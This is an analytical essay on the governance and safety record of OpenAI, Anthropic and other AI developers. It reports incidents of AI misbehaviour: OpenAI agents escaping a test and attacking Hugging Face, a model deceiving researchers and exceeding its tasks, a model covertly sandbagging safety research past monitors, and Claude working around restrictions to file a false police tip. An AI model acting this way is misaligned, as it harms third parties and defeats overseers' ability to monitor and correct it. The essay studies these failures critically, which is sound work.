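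The sequence of events comes from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), from Not For Private Gain, and from Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*:

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team saw agents reaching the internet without permission |
| 27 June | Staff linked suspicious activity to the test but advised that stopping it "was not required" |
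| 4–7 July | The agents' activity crashed an internal service; OpenAI repaired it and resumed testing |
| 8–13 July | Agents got out again and attacked Hugging Face |
| 16–17 July | Hugging Face announced the attack; OpenAI contacted it as a customer, to ask whether its own data were affected |
| 19–21 July | A security alert led OpenAI to the agents, and it announced that they were responsible |

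OpenAI's practice was poor. As at Texas City, milder versions of the same failure came first, and the people in charge didn't recognise them. OpenAI accepts that some early signals should have led it to act sooner. It explains that the leaders who handled the July crash didn't know the significance of what another team had seen in May. That makes the mistake easier to understand, but it also means warnings weren't reaching the people who needed them.

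OpenAI already had software that reads a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but it didn't run on these tests. The company later worked out that the current version of this software would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI had a good reason to test the models without their usual safeguards, because it wanted to measure what they could do. It is harder to see why nobody was monitoring them. When OpenAI repeated the test with the instructions and software from the customer version, the models' tendency to attack infrastructure could fall more than 100-fold. Protection was therefore much stronger in the product than in the laboratory, as the incentive-based assessor would have predicted.

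This incident deserves more weight than most AI incidents because models acted against their developer's wishes and nobody noticed for days. A much worse accident could begin the same way. Not For Private Gain notes that models from Anthropic and Meta have also got into other organisations' systems, but calls OpenAI's case arguably the most serious.

OpenAI's disclosure of the incident was much better than its safety practice. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that OpenAI went public one day after tracing the attack to its agents, and that Hugging Face's chief executive praised its cooperation. OpenAI also gave about 1,300 records of the agents' activity to two independent research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, which published a 91-page analysis. But Hugging Face had already announced the attack and reported it to the police, so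 OpenAI could not count on its role staying secret. OpenAI also asked both organisations to examine only the week from 7 to 13 July. The public account of the missed warnings in May and June therefore relies mainly on OpenAI's own investigation, which outside advisers such as the security company CrowdStrike helped to check.

The committee could not have prevented the attack by halting a release, because the model that led it was an internal one that OpenAI never meant to release. The committee's right of approval may extend to internal tests, but neither the contract nor OpenAI's definition of "safety and security" is public. Not For Private Gain could not establish whether the committee knew about the earlier escapes. OpenAI said the committee would oversee the investigation afterwards. Outside authorities have acted more publicly. By late August, according to CyberScoop, 15 state attorneys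 general had asked for more details and Alabama had issued a subpoena. California has since opened an investigation.

OpenAI also paused some of its training. On 26 August its largest planned training run was still on hold, and the company said its security work had caused costly delays. By 28 August it had restarted the run, according to Not For Private Gain. A pause like this is evidence that a company takes safety seriously, because it delays the company's own work, but outsiders can't tell how much of the time OpenAI would have needed anyway to repair its systems. The new rules for staff may matter more. After the most severe alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert was a false alarm.

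### A postponed listing and a cancelled model

Two decisions in September 2026 went against the incentive-based predictions. OpenAI had already filed its first paperwork for a stock-market listing when Altman said it would not go public that year, because it wanted to put safety and alignment first (Revell, 2026, *Sam Altman says OpenAI won't go public in 2026*). Two weeks later, the company confirmed it would not release a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra. The model reportedly "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*).

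Postponing the listing delays a chance to raise billions of dollars and keeps OpenAI free for a while from shareholders who can sell after one bad quarter. That is good for safety whatever the motive was, but it is less convincing as evidence that safety was the motive. Earlier reports had put the listing in 2027 or sooner, so the delay may be short. A company that cared nothing for safety might also have waited, because it was a bad time to sell shares: California was looking into the Hugging Face incident, and a congressional committee was investigating Altman's business dealings. Altman announced the decision, and there is no public sign that the Foundation asked for it.

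The cancelled model is closer to the kind of case the committee is meant to handle. OpenAI had planned to launch it in October as a major improvement on GPT-6 Astra, which was only weeks old. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, reports that the model tried to deceive OpenAI's researchers and acted outside its assigned tasks during testing. Cancelling the model and giving the reason were both good practice.

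But an agent that lies to its users and exceeds its instructions is also a bad product, so profit alone could be reason enough to deal with it, as with a fault that would shut a reactor. The decision to stop the model would be better evidence of OpenAI's motives if the model had endangered only people who weren't its users. OpenAI also hasn't said who made the decision, so it doesn't show whether the committee can use its power in practice. It would if the committee had stopped the model against Altman's wishes, but Altman may have stopped it himself.

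### The dismissal of three safety researchers

On 1 October 2026 news broke that OpenAI had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The company said an investigation had found that they "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It called this a breach of trust and denied that the dismissals were related to safety concerns or speaking out, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

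*OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter by the researchers Korbak, Wang and Balesni, gives a different account. Korbak was the technical contact for METR during the Hugging Face investigation, and says he was told the problem was how he communicated with METR. Balesni was working with other companies on keeping models' reasoning readable. According to the letter, he removed sensitive details before sharing documents and believed senior people at OpenAI supported the work. Wang had authorised access to an executive's email for recruiting, opened a sensitive message by accident and reported it within minutes. All three deny leaking information to the press.

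Neither account settles the matter. The letter gives details that OpenAI could contradict, and the company has replied only in general terms, which counts slightly in the researchers' favour. But employers often have legal reasons not to discuss a dismissal, and the researchers may not know everything the investigation found. The three cases also differ, so OpenAI could have been right about one and wrong about another.

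The dismissals' effect on other employees matters more than who was right. The researchers say that their former colleagues are now afraid to speak, and Millstone and Texas City show what can happen when staff believe that raising a problem will hurt them. The researchers also feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to stop working with METR. That hasn't happened. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* lists METR among four outside assessors it took on in November. It is much harder for outsiders to tell whether employees still speak freely.

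The structure appears in this episode only as the recipient of a complaint. The researchers addressed their letter to the Safety and Security Committee and two other oversight groups, but neither side has said the committee had any part in the dismissals. Even if the decision was justified, OpenAI disclosed it poorly, because it never explained which conduct it considered unacceptable.

### A model that did worse on safety research

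OpenAI has published a finding that outsiders would have struggled to make. *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (OpenAI, November 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra did worse work on some safety research without disclosing this. Staff had noticed the model abandoning working solutions and inventing obstacles. They then gave it matched coding tasks that differed only in their stated purpose. It completed about 16 per cent of the graded items when the stated purpose was to make models more capable, and about 10 per cent when it was to make them safer. An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, showed almost no difference.

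The drop was associated with the model's ethical doubts. Some of the tasks involved work such as teaching models to evade monitoring, and OpenAI thinks that an open refusal would arguably have been right in many such cases. The problem was the concealment, which OpenAI's monitors mostly missed. The company could not find the exact cause.

The monitors' failure counts against OpenAI's practice, especially because GPT-6 Astra had been on sale since September. But publishing the result is the most convincing example of disclosure in the record, because no victim had gone public and no regulator was asking. It probably lost OpenAI little business, since ordinary customers don't buy the model to do safety research, but it meant admitting that the company's monitoring had missed dishonest behaviour in its best product. OpenAI's legal structure played no obvious part, because any developer could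 have run the test and published the result.

The finding also makes spending on safety a less reliable way to judge a developer. If the gap were the same in everyday work, a safety team would get about five-eighths as much out of the model as a capabilities team, and an outsider who counted only the computing power each team used would not notice the difference.

### Critics and insiders

The *OpenAI Report Card* gives OpenAI poor marks, concluding that the company met the minimum requirements for nonprofit control but not their intent, and that it has dismantled its safety teams. Its facts are often useful, but its judgements are those of an opponent. For example, it criticises the Foundation for appointing Christiano "at the last minute", though he joined about six weeks before the deadline. It also criticises OpenAI for dropping the word "safety" from its mission statement, but Not For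 Private Gain, which is about as critical of the company, rated OpenAI as having kept its promise not to change the mission as part of the restructuring.

Not For Private Gain's review is more careful, and it shows how little outsiders can check. In September 2026 it went through 20 of OpenAI's commitments to the attorneys general. It could confirm that the company had kept five. It presumed eight more were intact because nothing public suggested otherwise, and it called three potentially broken. It judged one partly kept and one uncertain, and the other two were not yet due. The possible breaches include the rule that directors consider only the mission on safety questions, but the evidence for that is the incidents themselves, and directors who followed the rule could still have made bad decisions.

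OpenAI generally replies to its critics that the Foundation's control gives it the strongest mission-focused governance in the industry. It has also asked California to add shutdown controls and independent audits to the state's AI safety law, which would bind its competitors as well. Christiano (2026) offers a better standard in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, where he writes that the world should judge OpenAI and every other developer by "externally verifiable behavior and results". He also writes that he doesn't think the industry, OpenAI included, is on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level.

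Employees can see much that critics can't. On 24 November 2026 Axios reported, in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*, that many people at the two companies no longer believe their strongest internal models can be released safely. Both companies reportedly have internal models that are far more powerful than their public ones and have been hard to contain or control in tests. Some employees think the problem can be fixed, and others want training to stop. OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back, and that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe.

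The report is a serious warning, but it is hard to tell how widespread the fear is, because people who talk to reporters may be more worried than their colleagues. Managers at Texas City, by contrast, could see from the staff survey that the fear was common. The report also gives little help in comparing the two companies, because it describes much the same fear at both, despite their different legal structures.

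Some of the employees are discussing whether to keep future models for internal use only. If OpenAI did this, the committee couldn't use its best-known power, stopping a release, on those models. The Hugging Face attack came from an internal model, and the committee's authority over such models depends on a contract that the public hasn't seen.

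## Anthropic: a trust that appoints directors, and the record under competition

Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main rivals, has a different safeguard, the Long-Term Benefit Trust. This small group of outsiders chooses most of the company's directors, who oversee its managers. Anthropic (2026) announced on 20 November that it had completed its first sale of shares to the public, at $83 each. The new shareholders may gain if Anthropic releases models faster, but they have almost no say in whether it does.

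### Who elects the seven directors

Anthropic has five classes of shares, two of which determine who controls it. The trust holds the only Class T share, which lets it elect a majority of the board. A company owned by the seven co-founders holds the only Class F share, which carries 50.1 per cent of the votes on general shareholder matters. Neither share gives its holder any of the profits. The public bought Class A shares, which together carry the other 49.9 per cent, however many Anthropic sells. A founder could give away 98 per cent of their own shares and still have a say in how the Class F votes are cast, according to *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026).

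| Board seats | Who fills them |
|---|---|
| Three | The trust, acting alone |
| One | The trust, if the board's nominating committee agrees |
| Three | Shareholders in a general vote, which the founders' share decides |

News accounts disagree about the second row. Stokel-Walker reported that the trust can appoint and remove four directors. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, counted three, plus a seventh director whom the trust can appoint or remove only with the committee's consent. Anthropic's prospectus, the *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), reconciles the two counts. On its cover, the company states that the trust's directors will be a majority of the board, so the trust must hold at least four of the seven seats. Zinner (2026), in *Anthropic After the IPO*, used the final version of the prospectus and confirms that the trust elects four directors,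 one of whom needs additional approval.

The founders probably control that approval. Ortutay reports that they are expected to control the nominating committee, and KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026) notes that Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and a co-founder, sits on it. Stock-exchange rules normally require independent directors on such a committee, but Anthropic is exempt because the trust controls the board.

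Outside investors also lost a board seat with the listing. *Anthropic's corporate structure*, by the LessWrong contributor loops (2026), described the earlier arrangement, in which investors holding preferred shares elected one director, ordinary shareholders elected two and the trust elected four. The founders' share now decides all three seats that don't belong to the trust.

### A dispute over a release

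Suppose Anthropic has finished a model that would bring in billions of dollars. The trustees think it is too dangerous to release, and the founders disagree.

The trustees can't directly forbid the release. According to the prospectus, they have no authority over daily management or strategy (Popular AI, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*). *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (Bilanz, 2026) describes the trust as able to stop company decisions, but to stop a release it would apparently have to work through the directors. It is also unclear whether managers need the board's approval to release a model. Kevin Frazier, who directs a programme on AI law at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he didn't think he had seen an explicit rule requiring it.

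The times in this table are rough guesses:

| Move | What it requires | Likely time |
|---|---|---|
| Managers release the model | Possibly nothing from the board | Hours |
| The board orders them to wait | Four of seven votes | Days |
| The trust replaces one of its first three directors | Agreement among trustees and a willing candidate | Weeks or months |
| The trust replaces its fourth director | The nominating committee's consent as well | Perhaps never |
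| The founders overrule the trust | Support from employees | Weeks or months |

If the three directors elected by the general vote side with the founders, the release will be stopped only if all four of the trust's directors vote to stop it. Suppose each has an independent 80 per cent chance of doing so. The chance that all four do is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 41 per cent. Given enough time, the trust could replace any of its first three directors who refused. The result would then depend only on the fourth, and the chance of stopping the release would rise to 80 per cent.

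Removing a director without appointing a replacement may not be enough to stop the release. If one of the trust's four directors votes for it, the founders win 4–3. If the trust removes that director, the vote is 3–3, and under the charter in force in October, the chief executive, Dario Amodei, broke ties. The trust has also been slow to fill seats. In early October, loops noted that one of the trust's four seats had been empty since a director resigned in May.

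The founders can't remove the trust's directors, but they can block it from replacing the fourth director. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. They may not need a formal vote, because the founders might get the kind of support from staff and investors that let Altman defeat OpenAI's board in 2023.

The trust therefore has much more influence over several years than over several days. It can choose cautious directors long before any dispute, and they can appoint cautious managers. If it discovers a disagreement in the week of a launch, it will probably be too late to affect that launch.

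### Money, commitments and suppliers

Anthropic's reported losses make its finances look worse than they are. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter...* (Fortune, November 2026) puts the quarter's net loss at $23.3 billion on revenue of $17 billion. Most of that loss was an accounting charge on notes that convert into shares, and the operating loss was $567 million. Mowshowitz calculates that the company had positive cash flow in the first half of the year and $131 billion on hand before the listing.

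Anthropic's future spending is a bigger source of pressure. According to Zinner, the company has committed to pay about $900 billion over many years, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, with $70.7 billion due in the twelve months after September 2026. It expected to net about $117 billion from public and private share sales, which would bring its cash to roughly $250 billion. That would cover the first year's payments more than three times over but leave about $650 billion of the total unfunded. At the third quarter's rate, Anthropic would need almost ten years to bring in $650 billion in revenue, and that revenue would also have to cover salaries and all other costs.

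Anthropic can therefore afford to be careful for now, but only if it keeps growing quickly or raises more money. The payments fall due even if a safety problem delays sales, much like the debts of the nursing homes that private equity firms bought. As Mowshowitz reads the prospectus, Anthropic is telling investors that it will lose to its rivals unless it uses AI to develop better AI faster. A company that believes this has a reason to hurry even without pressure from shareholders.

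Some of the suppliers are also shareholders. By Zinner's figures, Amazon owned 14.6 per cent of Anthropic after the listing and Google owned 13.4 per cent. Seven companies, including Google, Nvidia, Microsoft and Broadcom, bought $26 billion of shares in the private sale, and five of the seven already sell Anthropic chips or computing capacity. When Anthropic trains larger models, these suppliers gain from the sales and also gain if their Anthropic shares rise. Google also develops competing models.

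These companies hold Class N shares, which carry no general vote, but their contracts may give them influence over Anthropic. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) found that Google could tie $30 billion of funding to revenue targets. Broadcom offered to lend up to $42 billion towards chip rental, at 9 per cent interest that Anthropic would add to the debt instead of paying in cash. If Anthropic borrowed the full amount and repaid nothing for three years, it would owe about $54 billion. Zinner cautions that no supplier is known to have used its contractual rights to pressure the company.

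### Does the trust protect the mission?

Anthropic argues in *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* that trustees with no financial interest in its success can balance the public's interests against those of shareholders. Its structure is better than OpenAI's on this point, because OpenAI's Foundation profits if the company's share price rises. Anthropic's founders also gave something up when they handed most board seats to outsiders. The original design increased the trust's share of the seats gradually, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*.

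The founders' 50.1 per cent also supports the company's case, because it prevents public shareholders from voting out the three directors who don't answer to the trust, even after a disappointing quarter. If the founders care more about safety than the average shareholder does, this makes Anthropic safer.

Critics doubt that the trustees would stand up to the founders. The founders helped choose the first trustees, and Frazier called the arrangement "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". Trustees now choose their successors by majority vote, but must tell the nominating committee in advance. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, told Ortutay that trustees who disagreed with the directors would have to go through the effort of removing them, and might not be able to remove a majority.

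Mowshowitz objects that the trust looks like a body for good corporate governance rather than AI safety. Its four members in October were Neil Shah, who runs a global health organisation; Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. They are distinguished and probably hard to bully. But none made a career in AI safety, so they may depend on the company's own staff to tell them when a model is dangerous.

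The structure protects the founders from shareholders, but it gives the public much less protection against the founders. Each founder owned about 240 million ordinary shares, worth roughly $20 billion at the offer price. They have pledged to give away 80 per cent of this, but a 1 per cent fall in the share price would still cost each of them about $40 million on the part they keep. An assessor has to look at their past conduct to judge whether they would accept such losses for safety.

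### A weaker promise to pause

In the first version of its safety framework, the 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised to pause training if its models' capabilities outran its safeguards. In February 2026 it replaced that promise with a narrower one, to consider a delay if its leaders believed both that Anthropic was ahead in the AI race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant.

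The company's main argument was that it wouldn't help anyone for Anthropic to stop training while its competitors pressed ahead, as co-founder Jared Kaplan told Time. He may be right, since a pause by the most careful developer might leave the least careful one in the lead. But the same argument applied in 2023, when Anthropic made the promise, and the company dropped the promise as it became more likely to have to keep it.

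Sceptics of safety frameworks had predicted this in 2024. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, a newsletter essay about who could stop Anthropic's next training run, describes the policy as "the mast it untied". In the company's defence, it changed the rule openly instead of breaking it in secret, and other developers also weakened their pledges. The change still counts against Anthropic, because it had asked people to trust it partly because of the old promise. The change came nine months before the listing, so public shareholders can't have caused it, although Anthropic may already have been preparing for them.

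### Claude on other people's websites

On 9 October 2026 Anthropic reported that its Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites during tests and internal use. Some of the sites belonged to US government agencies. In most cases, according to *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (Anthropic, October 2026), Claude met a restriction and worked around it instead of stopping.

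In July, for example, the small model Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The site marked the tip as spam, so it probably wasted little time. But Anthropic took two months to detect and report it, which the police called "unacceptable" (*After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip...*, Fortune, October 2026).

Anthropic described the impact as minimal, and the harm was clearly much smaller than in OpenAI's Hugging Face incident. But both companies let models act on the internet during tests and failed to notice what the models did. The delay in noticing matters more than the false police report because, like the overfilled towers at Texas City, it had causes that could also lead to a much worse failure. A monitoring system that misses such a report for weeks might also miss a model copying passwords.

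The response was better. Anthropic suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations, which makes some of them less realistic and probably slows its own work. It also published a pattern of misbehaviour that outsiders would have struggled to piece together from separate incidents. It may have felt some pressure to disclose this, since it filed its prospectus publicly 17 days later and investors would have been angry to learn about the incidents after buying shares.

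### Is the training delay a costly signal?

On 30 November, eleven days after the shares began trading, Dario Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from very large amounts of data. Amodei said the delay was meant to improve security and alignment (making models behave as their developers intend) and that no incident had prompted it. Smaller-scale research continues.

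Anthropic announced two other restrictions at the same time. It paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. As an experiment, it will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research into greater capabilities.

Anthropic's prospectus makes the announcement more surprising. In October, Mowshowitz had concluded from the prospectus that Anthropic would accept outside evaluators but wouldn't slow down unless the whole industry did. A month later, Anthropic slowed down alone, at least briefly.

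The training delay might cost about $0.8 billion, by either of two rough calculations. The first starts from the $70.7 billion that Anthropic owes over twelve months, or about $1.4 billion a week, and assumes that 10 per cent of what that money buys sits idle for six weeks. The second starts from the roughly $1.3 billion a week that the company earned in the third quarter, and assumes that the next model would raise revenue by 10 per cent but is released six weeks late. Both 10 per cent figures are guesses, and the true cost could be several times higher or close to zero.

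A loss of $0.8 billion is a lot to pay for good publicity, but it is only about a third of 1 per cent of Anthropic's cash. A company indifferent to safety might also have had other reasons to wait. Better security protects Anthropic's trade secrets as well as the public. The delay may also help it keep staff, whose fears Axios had reported six days earlier. The computers or the data might not have been ready before January anyway. The announcement came after the share sale had closed, so it couldn't reduce what Anthropic raised.

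The delay is still better evidence than a published framework, because the company loses time as soon as it starts waiting. It would be stronger evidence if Anthropic showed an outside assessor the original schedule and proof that the training run was ready to start. The pause on releases could cost the company more, since it has no end date and withholds finished products from customers. Outsiders can partly check the pause by watching when the next model goes on sale.

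The AI Futures Project (December 2026), a forecasting group, estimated in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* that the six-week training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of 2 to 3 days, or about 6 per cent of its length. Much of the gap between the two periods is plausible, because Anthropic's smaller experiments continue and its rivals haven't stopped. On this estimate, the delay is better evidence of Anthropic's willingness to make a sacrifice than of time gained for the world. The estimate doesn't measure what the security and alignment work might achieve in the meantime.

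### Before and after the listing

Comparisons between AI developers suffer from selection effects, but Anthropic's conduct can be compared before and after its listing. Its ownership changed on a known date, while its founders, most of its staff and its models stayed the same. If the theories of incentives are right, Anthropic should gradually become less cautious as shareholders, including employees who own shares, watch the share price.

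An assessor should decide now what to record, before knowing the results:

- the number of days between the end of training and release, and how many of the planned safety tests the company finishes in that time
- the time from an unintended action to its detection, and from detection to disclosure (about two months in total in the Philadelphia case)
- whether announced delays last as long as promised
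- every change to the safety framework, and whether it adds or removes an obligation
- how long the trust's board seats stay empty, and whether the trust ever removes a director

Comparing Anthropic with another company would help separate the effect of its listing from changes across the industry. OpenAI is the obvious choice because it postponed its own listing. Suppose the average time from an incident to its disclosure fell from 60 days to 50 at Anthropic, and from 60 to 30 at OpenAI. Anthropic's time fell by 20 days less than OpenAI's, so a difference-in-differences estimate would suggest that the listing made Anthropic's disclosures 20 days slower than they would otherwise have been.

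In practice, the estimate would be very uncertain because there would be only one company on each side. The investigations into the Hugging Face incident could also speed up OpenAI's disclosures for reasons unrelated to ownership. The two companies also react to each other. If Anthropic rushed a model out under pressure from shareholders, OpenAI might rush as well, and the comparison would not show the harm.

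The listing's effect is also hard to isolate because Anthropic's managers knew for months that it was likely, and they may have changed their behaviour well before November. The weakened promise to pause could be an early effect of the listing or have nothing to do with it. The training delay is the first observation after the listing and points towards more caution, but managers probably began planning it before the shares were on sale, so it would be a mistake to credit the new shareholders.

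The number of known incidents could also rise because Anthropic discloses more, even if the company becomes safer. Gadinis expects the public to get much more information from Anthropic now, partly because securities law requires it and partly because investors will ask questions.

The listing changed who Anthropic's shareholders are but gave them little power. If Anthropic's conduct stays the same, that could be because the founders' votes and the trust protected it, or because shareholders were never a threat. Losing founder control would be a harder test. The Class F share expires once the founders' jointly owned company has had fewer than three of the seven founders for 90 days, and public shareholders' votes would then decide the board seats that the founders fill now.

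## Public scorecards: do grades follow ownership?

Anthropic and OpenAI are both public benefit corporations, so comparing them with each other can't show how either differs from an ordinary for-profit developer. Public scorecards cover both kinds of company. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026) graded the safety practices of nine developers from the United States, China and France.

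The institute is a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, especially AI. Its staff gathered evidence on 37 indicators up to 3 June 2026, mostly from company documents, test results and news reports. They also sent 35 questions to each of the nine companies, and five replied. Seven outside experts in AI research and governance then gave the companies letter grades in six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety (preparing for AI that could match or exceed human abilities), governance and accountability, and information sharing. Each expert graded only the domains they knew about, and decided how much each indicator should count. The institute averaged the grades within each domain and then averaged the domains, counting an A as 4 and an F as 0.

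| Developer | Organisational form | Overall score | Governance | Risk assessment | Current harms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Public benefit corporation; a trust elects most directors | 2.66 | B | C+ | B- |
| OpenAI | Public benefit corporation; a nonprofit controls it | 2.28 | C | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | Part of Google, an ordinary for-profit | 2.01 | C- | C+ | C |
| Meta | Ordinary for-profit | 1.32 | D+ | D+ | D- |
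| Z.ai (China) | Ordinary for-profit | 0.88 | F | F | C- |
| Alibaba Cloud (China) | Ordinary for-profit | 0.87 | D- | F | C- |
| xAI | Ordinary for-profit; SpaceX bought it in February 2026 | 0.65 | F | D- | F |
| DeepSeek (China) | Ordinary for-profit | 0.47 | F | F | D- |
| Mistral (France) | Ordinary for-profit | 0.33 | F | F | F |

The last three failed overall, and nobody did better than a C+.

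The two public benefit corporations came first and second. If grades were unrelated to legal form, the chance of their taking the top two of nine places would be 1 in 36. But both are American-owned, while the four developers from outside the United States are all ordinary for-profits and all finished in the bottom five. Among the five American-owned companies alone, the chance of the two benefit corporations coming out on top would be 1 in 10. Size matters too, since a company as small as Mistral can't pay for as much safety research as Google or OpenAI.

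A larger sample would be hard to find. In *4% of AI Startups Prioritize Social Interests in Corporate Structure*, Idris found only four nonprofits or benefit corporations among 96 American startups working on generative AI. A larger sample also wouldn't remove the selection effect.

### Grades that leave out governance

Part of the match is built into the index. One of its indicators is the company's legal structure, which belongs to the governance domain, and that domain makes up a sixth of the overall score. (The other three indicators in the domain concern whistleblowing.) The governance grades widen the gaps between companies but don't produce the ranking. If the experts had given Anthropic the same governance grade as Google DeepMind, a C- (1.7) instead of a B (3.0), Anthropic's overall score would fall by 1.3 / 6, or about 0.22, to 2.44, and it would still come first. The same change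 would lower OpenAI's score by about 0.05 and leave it second.

Risk assessment and current harms allow a cleaner comparison, because company structure is not a criterion in either domain. In risk assessment, which covers tests for dangerous capabilities and the use of outside testers, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all got a C+. In current harms, which covers safety benchmarks, privacy, incidents and military use, Anthropic led with a B-, while OpenAI and Google DeepMind both got a C.

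Grades also vary widely among ordinary for-profits. Google DeepMind and Mistral are 1.68 points apart, about six times the gap between OpenAI and Google DeepMind. An assessor who knows only that a developer is an ordinary for-profit can therefore say little about its grade.

Whether a company answered the survey predicted its rank better than its legal form did. The five companies that replied took the top five places, although Z.ai beat Alibaba Cloud, which didn't reply, by only 0.01. Careful companies may be more willing to answer questions, but the answers also earn credit directly. Google hasn't published its whistleblowing policy, but the policy scored 5.6 out of 10, slightly more than OpenAI's published one, because Google described it in the survey. The institute acknowledges that it is difficult to tell poor transparency from poor practice.

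That difficulty is greatest with the Chinese developers. Voluntary public commitments are common in the United States, whereas Chinese companies mainly respond to laws, technical standards and drafts of future rules. The experts received a summary of those rules to help them account for this difference. Still, a missing policy document is weaker evidence about Z.ai than about Meta.

Mistral had a different complaint, telling Axios for *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* that the index penalises developers whose models customers can download and modify. It has a point about some indicators, such as whether a developer can stop customers from removing a model's safeguards. But a company that releases models this way can still publish a safety framework, and Mistral has none.

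Axios also notes that several of the experts share the institute's serious concerns about advanced AI. This could affect the ranking as well as the general level of the grades. One indicator is whether a company's leaders publicly acknowledge catastrophic risks, which favors companies whose founders voice worry about those risks over Mistral, whose leaders tend to play them down. What leaders say about these risks is not direct evidence of how well their company tests its models.

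A good grade did not guarantee safe conduct. The institute named OpenAI the leader in risk assessment, partly because it tested for so many dangers. In July, the month the index came out, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test of their hacking ability and attacked Hugging Face. The written comments were more useful than the grade, because they advised OpenAI to evaluate the risks of using models internally before putting them into broad internal use. One incident can't show whether the grades predict harm, but it suggests that the comments are worth reading.

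### Four developers weakened their promises to pause

According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause unilaterally if their models came close to specified dangers. Anthropic, for example, now promises to consider a delay in certain circumstances. The experts also noted that OpenAI's updated framework allows it to adjust its requirements in response to competitors' actions, that Google DeepMind had effectively voided its earlier pause commitments, and that Meta had backslid on its commitments. One expert thought Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board".

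Two of these companies are public benefit corporations and two are not, so the legal form evidently didn't protect the pledges. Competition is a more likely cause, because it affects all four. A promise to stop alone becomes harder to keep as rivals get closer, and each company that drops its promise gives the others a reason to do the same.

The companies' public statements fit this explanation. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each endorsed having the option to slow or pause development, and Google DeepMind's chief executive said he would support a pause. But all three set the condition that other well-resourced developers stop at the same time, under terms that everyone could verify. This resembles the middle region of Fudenberg and Koh's model, where firms race or hold back depending on what they expect from each other. As a partial exception, Anthropic decided in November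 to delay a training run without waiting for its rivals.

The weaker pledges remove an obligation to stop, but a company may still stop without one, as OpenAI did in September when it cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra. The changes therefore don't prove that the companies now test less or release more dangerous models. Nor do they establish the stronger claim that Stuart Russell, one of the experts, made in a comment on the Future of Life Institute's website, that companies plan to release new systems "even if it's demonstrably unsafe to do so".

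Assessors must also decide how to count a broken or weakened promise. Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Mistral have published no safety framework, so they had no detailed pledge to weaken. If an assessor penalised only retreats, these four would look more reliable than Anthropic, which published a detailed framework and then made it easier to keep. Assessors would do better to record both what a company promises now and how far that has changed. Anthropic would then get some credit for the detail of its framework and lose some for weakening it.

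### xAI before and after its change of owner

Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, also allows a before-and-after comparison because its legal form and owner have both changed. It registered in Nevada as an ordinary for-profit in March 2023 and became a benefit corporation, Nevada's version of the public benefit corporation, a month later. It quietly gave up that status in May 2024 but was still claiming it in court a year later. SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, bought xAI in February 2026. Between the index's December 2025 and July 2026 editions, xAI fell from fourth place to seventh and from a D to an F.

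xAI's change of legal form is a poor explanation for its fall. By December 2025, when it still ranked fourth, xAI had been an ordinary for-profit for 19 months. The index first came out in November 2024, so it has no grade from xAI's time as a benefit corporation to compare with the later ones.

The sale to SpaceX fits the dates better, but other things changed at about the same time. xAI answered the previous survey but not this one. The institute also added two indicators to the current harms domain, covering major safety incidents and military use. xAI failed that domain, and the experts cited reports that its Grok model had produced sexual images of children on a large scale. A similar record might have hurt its grade less under the old indicators.

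For a rough comparison, DeepSeek also fell from a D to an F, and the institute lists no change in its ownership. Subtracting one fall from the other, as in difference-in-differences, gives an estimated effect of zero for the sale. The estimate is very crude, since letter grades hide smaller changes and the two companies have little in common. The sale was also a weak test of ownership's effect, because Musk ran both the buyer and the company it bought.

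### Disclosure, wording and conduct

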